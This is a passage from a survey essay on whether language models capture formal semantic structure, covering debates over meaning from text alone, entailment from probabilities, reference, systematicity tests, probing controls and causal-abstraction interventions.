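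Wolfram planned to design the semantic grammar himself, not extract it from a network. It would be a "symbolic discourse language", an extension of his programming language to everyday statements. Given "I bought two pounds of apples", the Wolfram Language could represent the apples and calculate their nutritional value, but it could not represent "I bought". The extension would also need rules of inference, for example that if something moves from A to B and then from B to C, it has moved from A to C. This sounds much like Cyc. Wolfram wrote that people had done little on the basic categories of such a language since Aristotle, which overlooks the decades Lenat's team spent on them.

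Wolfram's *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016) connected his plan for a formal language with Leibniz's hope of turning law into calculation. In *Five Most Productive Years* (2024), Wolfram reported that the success of language models had finally led him to launch "a serious project" to build the language. Language models would translate between this language and English, and the formal language would keep the reasoning correct.

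He does not seem to have released it. Wolfram's release notes (2026) for the summer's new versions of Wolfram Language highlight an AI assistant, better tools for data and a symbolic representation of music. Wolfram's *Launching Version 15 of Wolfram Language & Mathematica* (2026) recommends the existing language as a safeguard, because when an AI turns a vague request into Wolfram Language code, the user can read the code to see how the AI interpreted the request. This is a version of the claim that language models make explicit formalisation feasible, and it does not depend on any semantic grammar inside the network.

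### Formal semantics and "green tea"

Linguists debated the implicit formalism at length in 2026, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article with other researchers' comments and the reply. Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they have made linguistic theory obsolete. They see language models as evidence that usage-based theories can work. These theories hold that people learn grammar from the statistics of what others say, and that grammatical categories have no sharp boundaries. The rival generative tradition, which began with Chomsky, explains language by formal structures and holds that children are born with a disposition towards some of them.

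In their comment, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas complained that the article devoted only three paragraphs to meaning. The article contrasted distributional semantics with Heim and Kratzer's textbook, as if the two were rival theories of what words mean. Goodale and Mascarenhas replied that formal semantics never had such a theory. Like Zimmermann, they see the omission as deliberate. A semanticist uses a placeholder for the concept of a lion, for example, and studies how meanings combine. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many theories of concepts, none generally accepted, and Goodale and Mascarenhas saw no reason to think that vectors had settled the question.

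Goodale and Mascarenhas also defended compositionality. By their account, Futrell and Mahowald argued that "green tea" means more than tea that is green but is not an arbitrary idiom like "kick the bucket", so compositionality must be a matter of degree. Goodale and Mascarenhas answered that the phrase has both a strictly compositional meaning, tea that is green, and a conventional use, and that only the similarity between the two comes in degrees. Similarly, people call one statement "far more true" than another, but few philosophers conclude that truth comes in degrees.

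This answer preserves the principle but requires listing the conventional use separately. The matrix for "green" in the earlier example approximates the conventional use but cannot isolate the strict meaning. A system that interprets ordinary text would need both.

Futrell and Mahowald replied with an analogy from biology. Mendel's laws of inheritance were a great achievement, but biologists did not stop there and declare that DNA was not really about inheritance. Similarly, Futrell and Mahowald said, language models now let linguists study the formal rules together with word meanings and context, which had been too hard to include before. They added that if formal semantic structure is at the core of linguistic competence, researchers should be able to recover it from any system that has that competence.

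That last argument is too strong, because two systems can reach the same result by different means. The reply itself discusses another critic's example of dolphins, which find prey by echolocation, and sharks, which do so by sensing electric fields. Even if language models turned out to interpret "every" without anything resembling Montague's functions, those functions could still be the right account of the word's truth conditions, and perhaps of how people understand it.

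### Could networks have learned formal structures?

Some grammars build nested phrases and assign them probabilities, so a system can be both statistical and structured. Some critics nevertheless think that no search for such structures in a language model could succeed. They argue that a model learns the statistics of strings, and that Chomsky showed in 1957 that these statistics cannot capture grammar. Futrell and Mahowald point out that Chomsky's argument applied to the simple statistical methods of the time, which only looked at a few preceding words. A system that learns from strings may also represent other things, just as children learn from sounds but know more than sounds. These replies are a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but they don't establish what any particular network has learned.

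McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, describes networks that have a formal theory built into them. He and his colleagues trained a network on many small artificial languages whose syllables all obeyed one generative theory. The network then needed only 100 examples to learn the syllable patterns of a new language, while standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had seen. Distinctions that were absolute in the theory became matters of degree in the network, which McCoy takes as a sign that the generative and usage-based traditions can be combined.

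McCoy's experiment concerned syllables, not meaning, and the researchers had deliberately put the theory into the network. He suggests that ordinary language models might pick up formal tendencies on their own, from their architecture or from the highly structured computer code in their training data, but he leaves this as an open question. Futrell and Mahowald agree that it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if a network had arrived at its structures unaided, but they give more credit to the distributional tradition because language models descend from it. That is historically fair, but the origin of a method does not settle what a network has learned by it.

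A related dispute concerns "impossible languages", artificial languages that break rules all human languages seem to obey. Some critics hold that a network that could learn these as easily as English would reveal nothing about people. A 2024 study that Futrell and Mahowald co-wrote found that language models had more trouble with every such language tested than with English. Futrell and Mahowald now think the pattern of difficulties matters more than classifying languages as possible or impossible.

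Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski, the article's harshest critics, called its middle position an illusion that rests on a caricature of everyone else's. Futrell and Mahowald had contrasted general-purpose learners with learners that have built-in rules for language, but Heinz and Rawski argued that every learner has hard limits that suit it to some tasks and not others. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald accept that this is trivially true, since no learner can consider hypotheses that it cannot compute. They say the surprise is that such limits explain little of what large networks learn, while weaker preferences among the remaining hypotheses explain a lot.

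Heinz and Rawski also object that language models have revealed almost no new facts about language and explained nothing of theoretical importance. They note that the tests researchers use on language models come from linguistic theory. Futrell and Mahowald accept this last point and say that their own experiments would have been impossible without linguistics. The two sides differ less than their tone suggests, since both hold that the weights alone explain nothing. They disagree about whether studying the weights is a promising way to find an explanation.

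### Weights that nobody can read

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi made the much stronger claim that language models are genuine theories of language. He argued that they are exact enough to run on a computer and cover the language as a whole, which no generative grammar does.

The obvious objection to calling a language model a formalisation is that nobody can read its weights, which are billions of numbers, none of which stands for "every". A weather simulation also involves more numbers than anyone could read, but meteorologists can read the equations it solves, which describe air, water and heat. A language model's equations would be the same if its designers had trained it on chess games. Everything specific to English is in the weights, so as a theory of English the model does not meet the requirement of explicit rules.

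The main difficulty is that there is no account of what a language model's weights do together, even for models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published everything, including the weights and training data. Some researchers doubt that a short account exists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, has argued that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. The history of Cyc suggests that simple rules may not capture common sense either.

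One can reply that a theory and the system it describes are different things. Nobody can read English grammar off a speaker's neurons either, but linguists do not conclude that speakers have no grammar. A grammar is a linguist's theory about speakers, and it can be correct even if no part of the brain matches any of its rules. Futrell and Mahowald borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "real patterns" for descriptions of this kind. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although few have ever thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads corresponds to that particular belief. We can still predict what people do by attributing beliefs to them. A formal grammar might describe a language model in the same way.

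The reply works against anyone who infers from unreadable weights that a network cannot have an implicit formalism. But it undermines Piantadosi's claim, because it makes the language model one of the things a theory describes. The formalisation would be the set of rules that somebody writes about the network, and until somebody writes them, the network's use of English is unexplained, as people's is.

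A language model is easier to study than a person because researchers can choose what it learns from, copy it, and change its internal states one at a time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) distinguishes three things that a language model might help to explain: how people use language, what they know when they know a language, and how they acquire it. In each case the language model serves as a scientific model on which researchers can test hypotheses, and it does not have to be readable to be useful for this.

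Calling the hidden system a formalism still requires more than finding some rules that describe the network, because every function fits some description. The weights themselves describe the network without explaining it. A serious candidate would have to be far shorter than the weights, and it would have to predict how the network handles sentences researchers had not tried and how it responds when they change its internal states. Futrell and Mahowald warn that a flexible enough method of interpreting a network can find structure that is not there. Janssen and Zadrozny's proof raised the same problem for compositionality.

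For "Every student read a book", the rules would have to include something that functions like Montague's entries for "every" and "a", and the network's answers about Ann and Ben would have to depend on it. Some philosophers and linguists think it is pointless to look for such rules, because a network trained only on text could not have learned what any of the words mean.

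## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to achieve. Understanding an expression, in their account, means working out the intent behind it.

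A listener starts from the standing meaning that convention gives an expression. A colleague who hears a teacher say "Every student read a book" combines the sentence's standing meaning with what he knows about her and infers that she is praising her class. Bender and Koller require only that standing meanings connect to something outside language, for example by providing a way to test whether a sentence is true in a model of the world, and they do not choose between theories that meet this requirement.

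Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model's training data consist only of form.
2. Meaning relates form to something that is not language.
3. Examples of form alone do not contain enough information to learn that relation.

If all three hold, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and more text would not help.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller defend the last premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but he is so good at finding statistical patterns that he learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

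The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" stand for, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help her.

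Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models give sensible advice. They were trained on far more than the chat of two islanders, including a great deal of text about bears, so conversation is a much weaker test of the argument than it seemed in 2020. But the octopus would also fail a test that does not depend on conversation, because if someone showed him a coconut and a mango, he could not tell which was the coconut.

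Bender and Koller point out that children do not learn language from form alone. For example, Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but it does not settle whether a learner that reads trillions of words could learn meaning from text alone.

Bender and Koller also consider a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argue that it could not run a program, because the code does not show what the programs do with their inputs. They concede that tests are an exception. A test such as "assert x == 3" stops the program if x is not 3, and since programmers expect their tests to pass, these lines reveal which expressions have the same value. But Bender and Koller add that somebody would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests as tests.

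### What a learner can work out from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) turned this exception into a mathematical question. The learner is a program that can query, for any two expressions and any context, whether the expressions have the same value there. After finitely many queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot make queries, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language, without needing to know what the values are.

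Emulation is always possible for a strongly transparent language, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The small arithmetic language of numerals, sums and products is an example, because (1 + 2) is three in every sentence. The learner goes through all strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as the expression it is studying. It stops at the first match and records that string's position in the order. If the order begins 1, 2, 3, then (1 + 2) and (2 + 1) both match the third string and get the number 3. The shortest match for (2 × 3) has five symbols, so its number is above 4,680. The number need not equal the expression's value, because the other program only checks whether two numbers are the same. The search always ends, because every expression matches itself.

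Many languages are not strongly transparent. A variable in a program can have different values in different places, as can a pronoun in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programming languages, each with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. Every program sets a number n and contains an expression that tests whether n is less than M. The learner has to find out in which contexts this expression has the same value as "True", but it can test only finitely many values of n. If the expression is true for all of them, M may be infinite, or it may be one more than the largest n tested. For larger n, the expression is true in the first case and false in the second, and the learner cannot tell which case it is in. So no learner can emulate every language in the family.

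The standard is very strict because the learner must be right about infinitely many contexts. A person given the same answers could not identify M either. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The authors did not claim to have proved anything about English, but they expected it to be harder than code because its meanings also depend on the world outside the text.

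Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on equations between logical formulas, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T is true and F is false. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's internal states, to decide whether two new formulas had the same value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, against about 50% with an untrained network. When they changed the language so that a negation could reverse the meaning of letters elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%. When the training data left out equations of the form a = a, the probe did no better than chance, apparently because the network had too little evidence of what "=" meant.

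Wu and colleagues studied English sentences in which swapping two phrases for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances, but someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she does not know that they are the same man. Probes on GPT-2 and BERT, another early network, could not reliably tell the two kinds of pair apart. Both networks are too old for this to be much evidence about current ones.

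### Entailment from probabilities

Ordinary text contains clues to meaning besides assertions. After "I have two cats", few people would add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, such habits make it possible to work out which sentences entail which from an ideal language model, meaning one that gives every text exactly the probability with which people produce it.

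In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Write p(xy) for the probability that a speaker says x and then y. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx).

Suppose that there are two students, and that the number who read a book is equally likely to be zero, one or two. Speakers know the number, and each says two sentences from this list, possibly the same one twice:

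- None: "No student read a book."
- Some: "Some student read a book."
- Every: "Every student read a book."

If neither student read a book, only None is true. If one did, only Some is true. If both did, Some and Every are both true, and the speaker chooses each half the time. This gives

p(Every, Some) = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

p(Every, Every) = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

p(Some, Every) = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

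p(Some, Some) = 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12.

The top two are equal, so "Every student read a book" entails "Some student read a book". The bottom two differ, so the second sentence does not entail the first. Finding this out requires only the frequencies of the strings.

Nobody talks like these speakers. In the more realistic version, which follows the philosopher Paul Grice's work on cooperative conversation, a sentence becomes more probable the more it tells the listener and less probable the more it costs to produce, for instance because it is long. With $ for the end of the text, x entails y exactly when

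p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left-hand side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right-hand side compares saying y twice with saying it once and stopping. If x entails y, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, so the two ratios are equal. According to a later correction, rare pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also pass the test.

Counting sentences in a corpus would not be enough to apply it. Merrill and colleagues estimated that for four-word sentences, counting would take about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, and for ten-word sentences about 10 million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate.

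They also proved, more generally, that if any difference in meaning between sentences would make some text more or less probable, then the ideal probabilities determine every entailment, however people choose their words. The proof does not provide a way to calculate the entailments.

### The test on real language models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to language models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, using large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand one. In theory, the score should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise.

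The scores distinguished entailing from non-entailing sentence pairs well above chance, and were generally more accurate for better language models. But entailing pairs had higher scores, the opposite of what was predicted. The prediction did hold for logical connectives, as in "I saw James" and "I saw James or Olivia", and mostly for numbers.

Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. They looked for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them and found that the share ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news. For speakers who always avoid redundancy, they estimated a few thousandths of one per cent at most. Some of the redundant sentences were repetitions. For example, a reviewer who had already complained of a lemon in his beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others stated a conclusion after the reasons for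 it. If writers often do that, an entailed sentence can be a likely continuation. The researchers offered this only as a first sketch, and errors in the language models' estimates could also have reversed the relation.

The reversed score measures more than how many words two sentences share. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". Each continuation repeats one name, yet the reversed score worked better than the original score on pairs like these. Entailment therefore leaves traces in the probabilities, but the researchers needed people's labels to discover which way to read them, so the experiment does not show that entailment can be extracted from raw text alone.

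### What a single sentence leaves out

Entailment concerns standing meaning, whereas Bender and Koller's definition is about what speakers intend. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculated how much of an intended meaning M a listener can recover from an utterance U without its context C, which includes any earlier conversation. The uncertainty about M that remains once one knows U has two parts:

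H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about meaning that remains once the context is known, which is usually small because people mostly understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the information about meaning that the context adds to the words. Suppose that three quarters of the people who say "Every student read a book" intend the any-book reading, the rest intend the same-book reading, and the context always makes clear which. Then H(M | U, C) is zero and the context adds about 0.81 bits. A system that sees only the sentence does best by always choosing the any-book reading, and it will be wrong a quarter of the time however much text it was trained on.

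Cheng and Cotterell tested their limits on Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out pronouns. In about 900,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth had a missing pronoun. They calculated that a system using only the words could identify the intended pronoun in at most about 93% of the lines. A rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right in 85%, and six language models, three of them also trained on images, did not do much better.

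A person who read one subtitle at a time would face the same limit. Language models normally receive a whole document or conversation, which supplies some of the missing context. Cheng and Cotterell leave open how far that would raise the limit. Their result explains why the teacher's sentence cannot reveal which students she means, but it is not specific to learning from text.

### Do a language model's words refer?

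In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning has to relate form to something outside language. They think the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, people, like language models, do not directly perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks, and the relations that give such words their meaning can be learned from text.

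The idea that meaning can be learned from text alone is more convincing for "prime number" than for "red". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares language models to people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like. Their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people in most respects but differs on colour.

Montague's semantics has a related gap, since it does not settle which objects are wolves and which are sheep. Relations among concepts could explain how a text-trained system knows that wolves are animals and hunt sheep, but they do not obviously make its word "wolf" refer to wolves. Anders Søgaard thinks reference can probably still be learned from text, because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across media such as text and images. If so, a word's place in the pattern might fit only one kind of thing.

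Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw instead on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Most people who mention the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him and could not pick him out in a photograph. They can still refer to him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A language model's training text consists of strings with such histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer as well. On this view, the octopus might refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one.

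It matters here whether a language model takes part in the linguistic community or only reproduces its texts. A photocopier can reproduce a page that refers to Peano without itself referring to him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises a difficulty for the view that language models merely pass on other people's meanings. If a model makes up a name for something no author has named, the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

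In June 2026 the journal *Computational Linguistics* published an "internalist rejoinder" to Mandelkern and Linzen by Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy. Internalists explain meaning by what is in the speaker's mind, so for them a chain of past uses is not enough, and one would also have to know what the network itself associates with the word. Ellie Pavlick, who researches neural networks and is not an internalist critic, also thinks that studying the networks' representations should settle the matter and that thought experiments alone cannot. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a system trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

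### Images, running code and actions

Most leading systems of 2025 and 2026 no longer fit the premise that the training data consist only of form, because developers also train them on images, on people's judgements of their answers, on whether the programs they write pass tests, and on whether their actions on a computer achieve a goal. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner with such data could acquire meaning to the extent that the data represent what people intend.

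Code is the clearest case of a model learning from more than text. Bender and Koller defined the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a system that runs programs during training sees samples of that meaning, which the code on GitHub lacked. Actions provide similar evidence for some English sentences. If a user asks an agent to delete the oldest file in a folder, the folder's contents afterwards show whether it did. An agent with access to a library's records could check whether "Every student borrowed a book" is true, much as Zettlemoyer and Collins's program checked questions about Texas against a database.

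Experiments on images have had mixed results. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes networks trained on artificial data that used separate symbols for a thing in the surroundings and the word for it. The networks learned which symbols belonged together, and predicted a word more confidently when the matching thing was present. Similar trends appeared with dialogues about real pictures.

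In BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text, images have helped little. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), most entries that used them did not beat the baselines, and some became worse at language, partly because picture captions are linguistically poor. It also notes that a change affecting word meaning will show up only in tests of word meaning. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) considers it unproven that connecting a system to images makes its representations of meaning more robust. These were mostly small networks, but the pattern is plausible, because pictures can show what "book" applies to but add much less to what text already shows about "every".

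### Which parts of meaning text can supply

A text-trained system has a better chance of learning entailment than any other part of formal semantics. People's choices of what to say depend on entailment, and the impossibility proof rules out only perfect emulation of certain languages.

Whether text is enough to judge if a sentence is true in a situation depends on how the system learns about that situation. If a text lists all the students and the books each of them read, a system that has learned entailment can evaluate both readings of "Every student read a book" from that text alone. If nobody has described the situation, someone or something has to observe it.

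The deepest disagreement is about reference. Externalists can accept that a text-trained system's words refer, but recognising the things they refer to takes contact with the world, through a camera, a database or an action. Montague's theory does not supply that contact either. A network that had learned entailment from text would therefore have much of what Montague set out to explain, for far more of English than his fragments covered. Experiments are needed to find out whether any network has got that far, including tests of whether it can work out what words refer to in a small world described to it.

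## What evidence would show that a language model captures structured meaning?

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, test language models on small worlds of six people. A text states who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child, and the language model then has to answer questions such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" In the task's formal notation, the phrase is friend(parent(amber)). Suppose that one such world includes these facts:

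- Amber's parent is Bryan, and Dana's parent is Chris.
- Bryan's friend is Felicia, and Chris's friend is Eli.
- Chris's enemy is Amber.

The answer is Felicia. A network with an implicit formalism would find Amber's parent and then that person's friend. But a network could also produce "Felicia" from memory, by luck or by a trick that happens to work for this question, so the answer alone is weak evidence of how the network reached it.

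### What the hypothesis predicts

If a language model has an implicit formalism, three things should be true of it:

- Different readings of a sentence put the network in different states. Any change in the text changes the network's state somehow, so the difference has to matter. If the context shows that "Every student read a book" has the same-book reading, the network's answer to "Did Ann and Ben read the same book?" must depend on the state that distinguishes this reading from the other.
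- A phrase has the same state, or one that works in the same way, in different wholes. The state for "Amber's parent" should serve equally well in "Amber's parent's friend" and "Amber's parent's enemy".
- The network interprets new combinations of familiar parts correctly, and does so because it reuses these states.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". They concluded that the mind must contain structured representations, in which "John", "loves" and "Mary" are parts that can change places. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that many researchers who cite this argument instead test behavioural systematicity, which is whether a network handles new combinations correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn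 were concerned with representational systematicity, meaning that the internal states themselves consist of reusable parts.

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, similarly distinguishes a system whose outputs follow compositional rules from one that people can break down into parts according to those rules. Some researchers build the second kind by giving each component a meaning in advance. In an ordinary language model, only the input and output have agreed meanings, so researchers need experiments to find out what, if anything, the components in between mean.

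### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A language model's training data may include a well-known test sentence and its answer. Randomly generated worlds avoid this problem because nobody has written about the people in them before. Shortcuts are harder to exclude, since a program can turn "the friend of the parent of Amber" into friend(parent(amber)) just by dropping a few words and adding brackets. Evelo and colleagues therefore also use arbitrary symbols, with h for Amber, k for "parent" and x for "friend", so that the right formula is x(k(h)) and copying the words no longer works.

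Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In one test, an animal sees two red shapes and then has to choose a pair of matching blue shapes over a red shape paired with a blue one. Success seemed to show that the animal had grasped the relation "same", but later experiments found that some animals were only responding to how varied the set of shapes was.

How demanding a test is depends on what the learner has already seen. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity:

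| Level | What the learner can handle |
|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations, if each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position |
| Quasi | The same, including sentences with embedded clauses |
| Strong | Words in grammatical positions they never had in training |

A learner that has seen "Mary" only as an object needs strong systematicity to understand "Mary loves John". Vegner and colleagues found that many popular tests require less. In SCAN, a 2018 test, networks translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Even with 98% of the commands held back for testing, each test command without an "and" still appeared in the training data eight times on average. A network therefore needs only weak systematicity to score well on such a test.

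A network can also fail a test even if it captures structured meaning. COGS, a test from 2020, asks networks to translate sentences into logical forms. Other researchers later removed unnecessary symbols from the formulas and changed how they numbered the variables, without altering any meanings. The same kinds of network then did much better on new sentence structures, so their earlier failures were partly due to notation. A network might fail, too, because its later layers do not use its well-structured states.

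Researchers rarely know which combinations a large language model's training text contained, so they can seldom show that the model is strongly systematic. A more practical approach is to change the conditions and see whether the model still performs well. One network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn extremely well. When researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid, because it had learned streets that do not exist.

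Good tests can thus rule out shortcuts one by one. Fodor and Pylyshyn would go further and infer structured states from sufficiently systematic behaviour. That inference is what is in dispute for language models, and a network that behaved systematically without structured states would refute it. Finding out whether a model has such states therefore requires examining its internal states directly.

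### Probes and random labels

Researchers can train probes, like those Wu and colleagues used on logical formulas, on the vectors a network computes for the words of many sentences. If a probe then predicts some property of the words in new sentences, the vectors contain information about that property. But a powerful probe may have learned the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Book" might be a 7 and "read" a 31. Such labels have no connection with grammar or meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined

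selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe picks out the nouns that stand for people, such as "student" and "parent", with 95% accuracy. The researchers then toss a coin for each noun, label it heads or tails, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. It scores 90%. The selectivity is the gap between the two scores, only five percentage points, so the 95% is poor evidence that the network distinguishes people from things. If the probe had scored 55% on the random labels, its 95% on the real ones would be much stronger evidence.

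Hewitt and Liang's own results included a case much like this. They probed ELMo, a network from 2018, for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |

The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a point in accuracy but lost most of its selectivity. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but linear probes were more selective on the second. The first layer's advantage may therefore mean only that individual words are easier to recognise there, not that the layer represents grammar better.

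Random labels are not a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the network for the property instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method, but the researchers' other experiments suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

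A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which states from a network's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the controls.

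Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that a network's states contain the information, not that the network uses it. In some experiments, researchers could decode properties that were irrelevant to the network's task, or even random noise in the data. In another, a network's states contained the hidden quantities it needed for a calculation, but the network did not use them on new combinations and got the answers wrong.

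### Swapping the state for "Amber's parent"

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing how this affects the answer. In a swap, or interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its state from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish.

Suppose that they think they have found the state for "Amber's parent" in a run on "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" They also run the network on "Who is Dana's parent's enemy?", to which the answer is Amber. Then they replace the state for "Amber's parent" in the original run with the state for "Dana's parent". The new answer shows what the swapped state does:

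| Answer after the swap | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Eli | The network looks up the friend of whoever the state stands for, now Chris. |
| Felicia | The network does not use this state. |
| Amber | The state already held the final answer to the other question. |

Only "Eli" fits the hypothesis. The other question has to be about an enemy, because if it were "Who is Dana's parent's friend?", the model would answer "Eli" after the swap even if the researchers had only copied over a finished answer. They repeat the test with many pairs of questions and calculate the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

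In practice, a network rarely keeps a meaning in its own separate group of numbers. It spreads information about "Amber's parent" over many numbers that also carry other information. A method called distributed alignment search therefore has a computer look for a direction in the vector space that carries only the relevant information. If b is the original state, s is the state from the other run and u is a direction of length 1, the new state is

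b + (u · (s − b)) u.

This replaces the part of b that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The computer adjusts u until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that current methods directly optimise the same accuracy that researchers then use to judge success. Researchers therefore need to check the result on questions that were not used to find u.

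### Causal abstraction

One can write the procedure for answering the question as two steps:

p = parent(Amber)

answer = friend(p)

If someone sets p to Chris and changes nothing else, the answer changes from Felicia to Eli. A network implements this procedure to the extent that some part of its state can be matched with p, so that changing that part has the same effects as changing p. This idea is called causal abstraction, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. For "Every student read a book", the procedure might be one of Montague's derivations, with a step for each phrase.

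One example is a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results. Researchers could not match these comparisons with groups of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the network's vector space, which describes the same states along different axes.

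Geiger and colleagues also borrow three conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. If the state for "Amber's parent" mistakenly stood for Chris, the network would answer "Eli", and the mistaken state could explain that error.

### The objection that any procedure fits

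Matching a network to a procedure depends on a translation between the network's states and the procedure's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, researchers can match any procedure to any network that solves the task. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, chiefly that the network's states preserve all the information in the input. An unrestricted translation can recover the whole input from a state, compute what the procedure would do with it, and pick a new state that leads to that answer, so the translation carries out the computation that researchers credit to the network.

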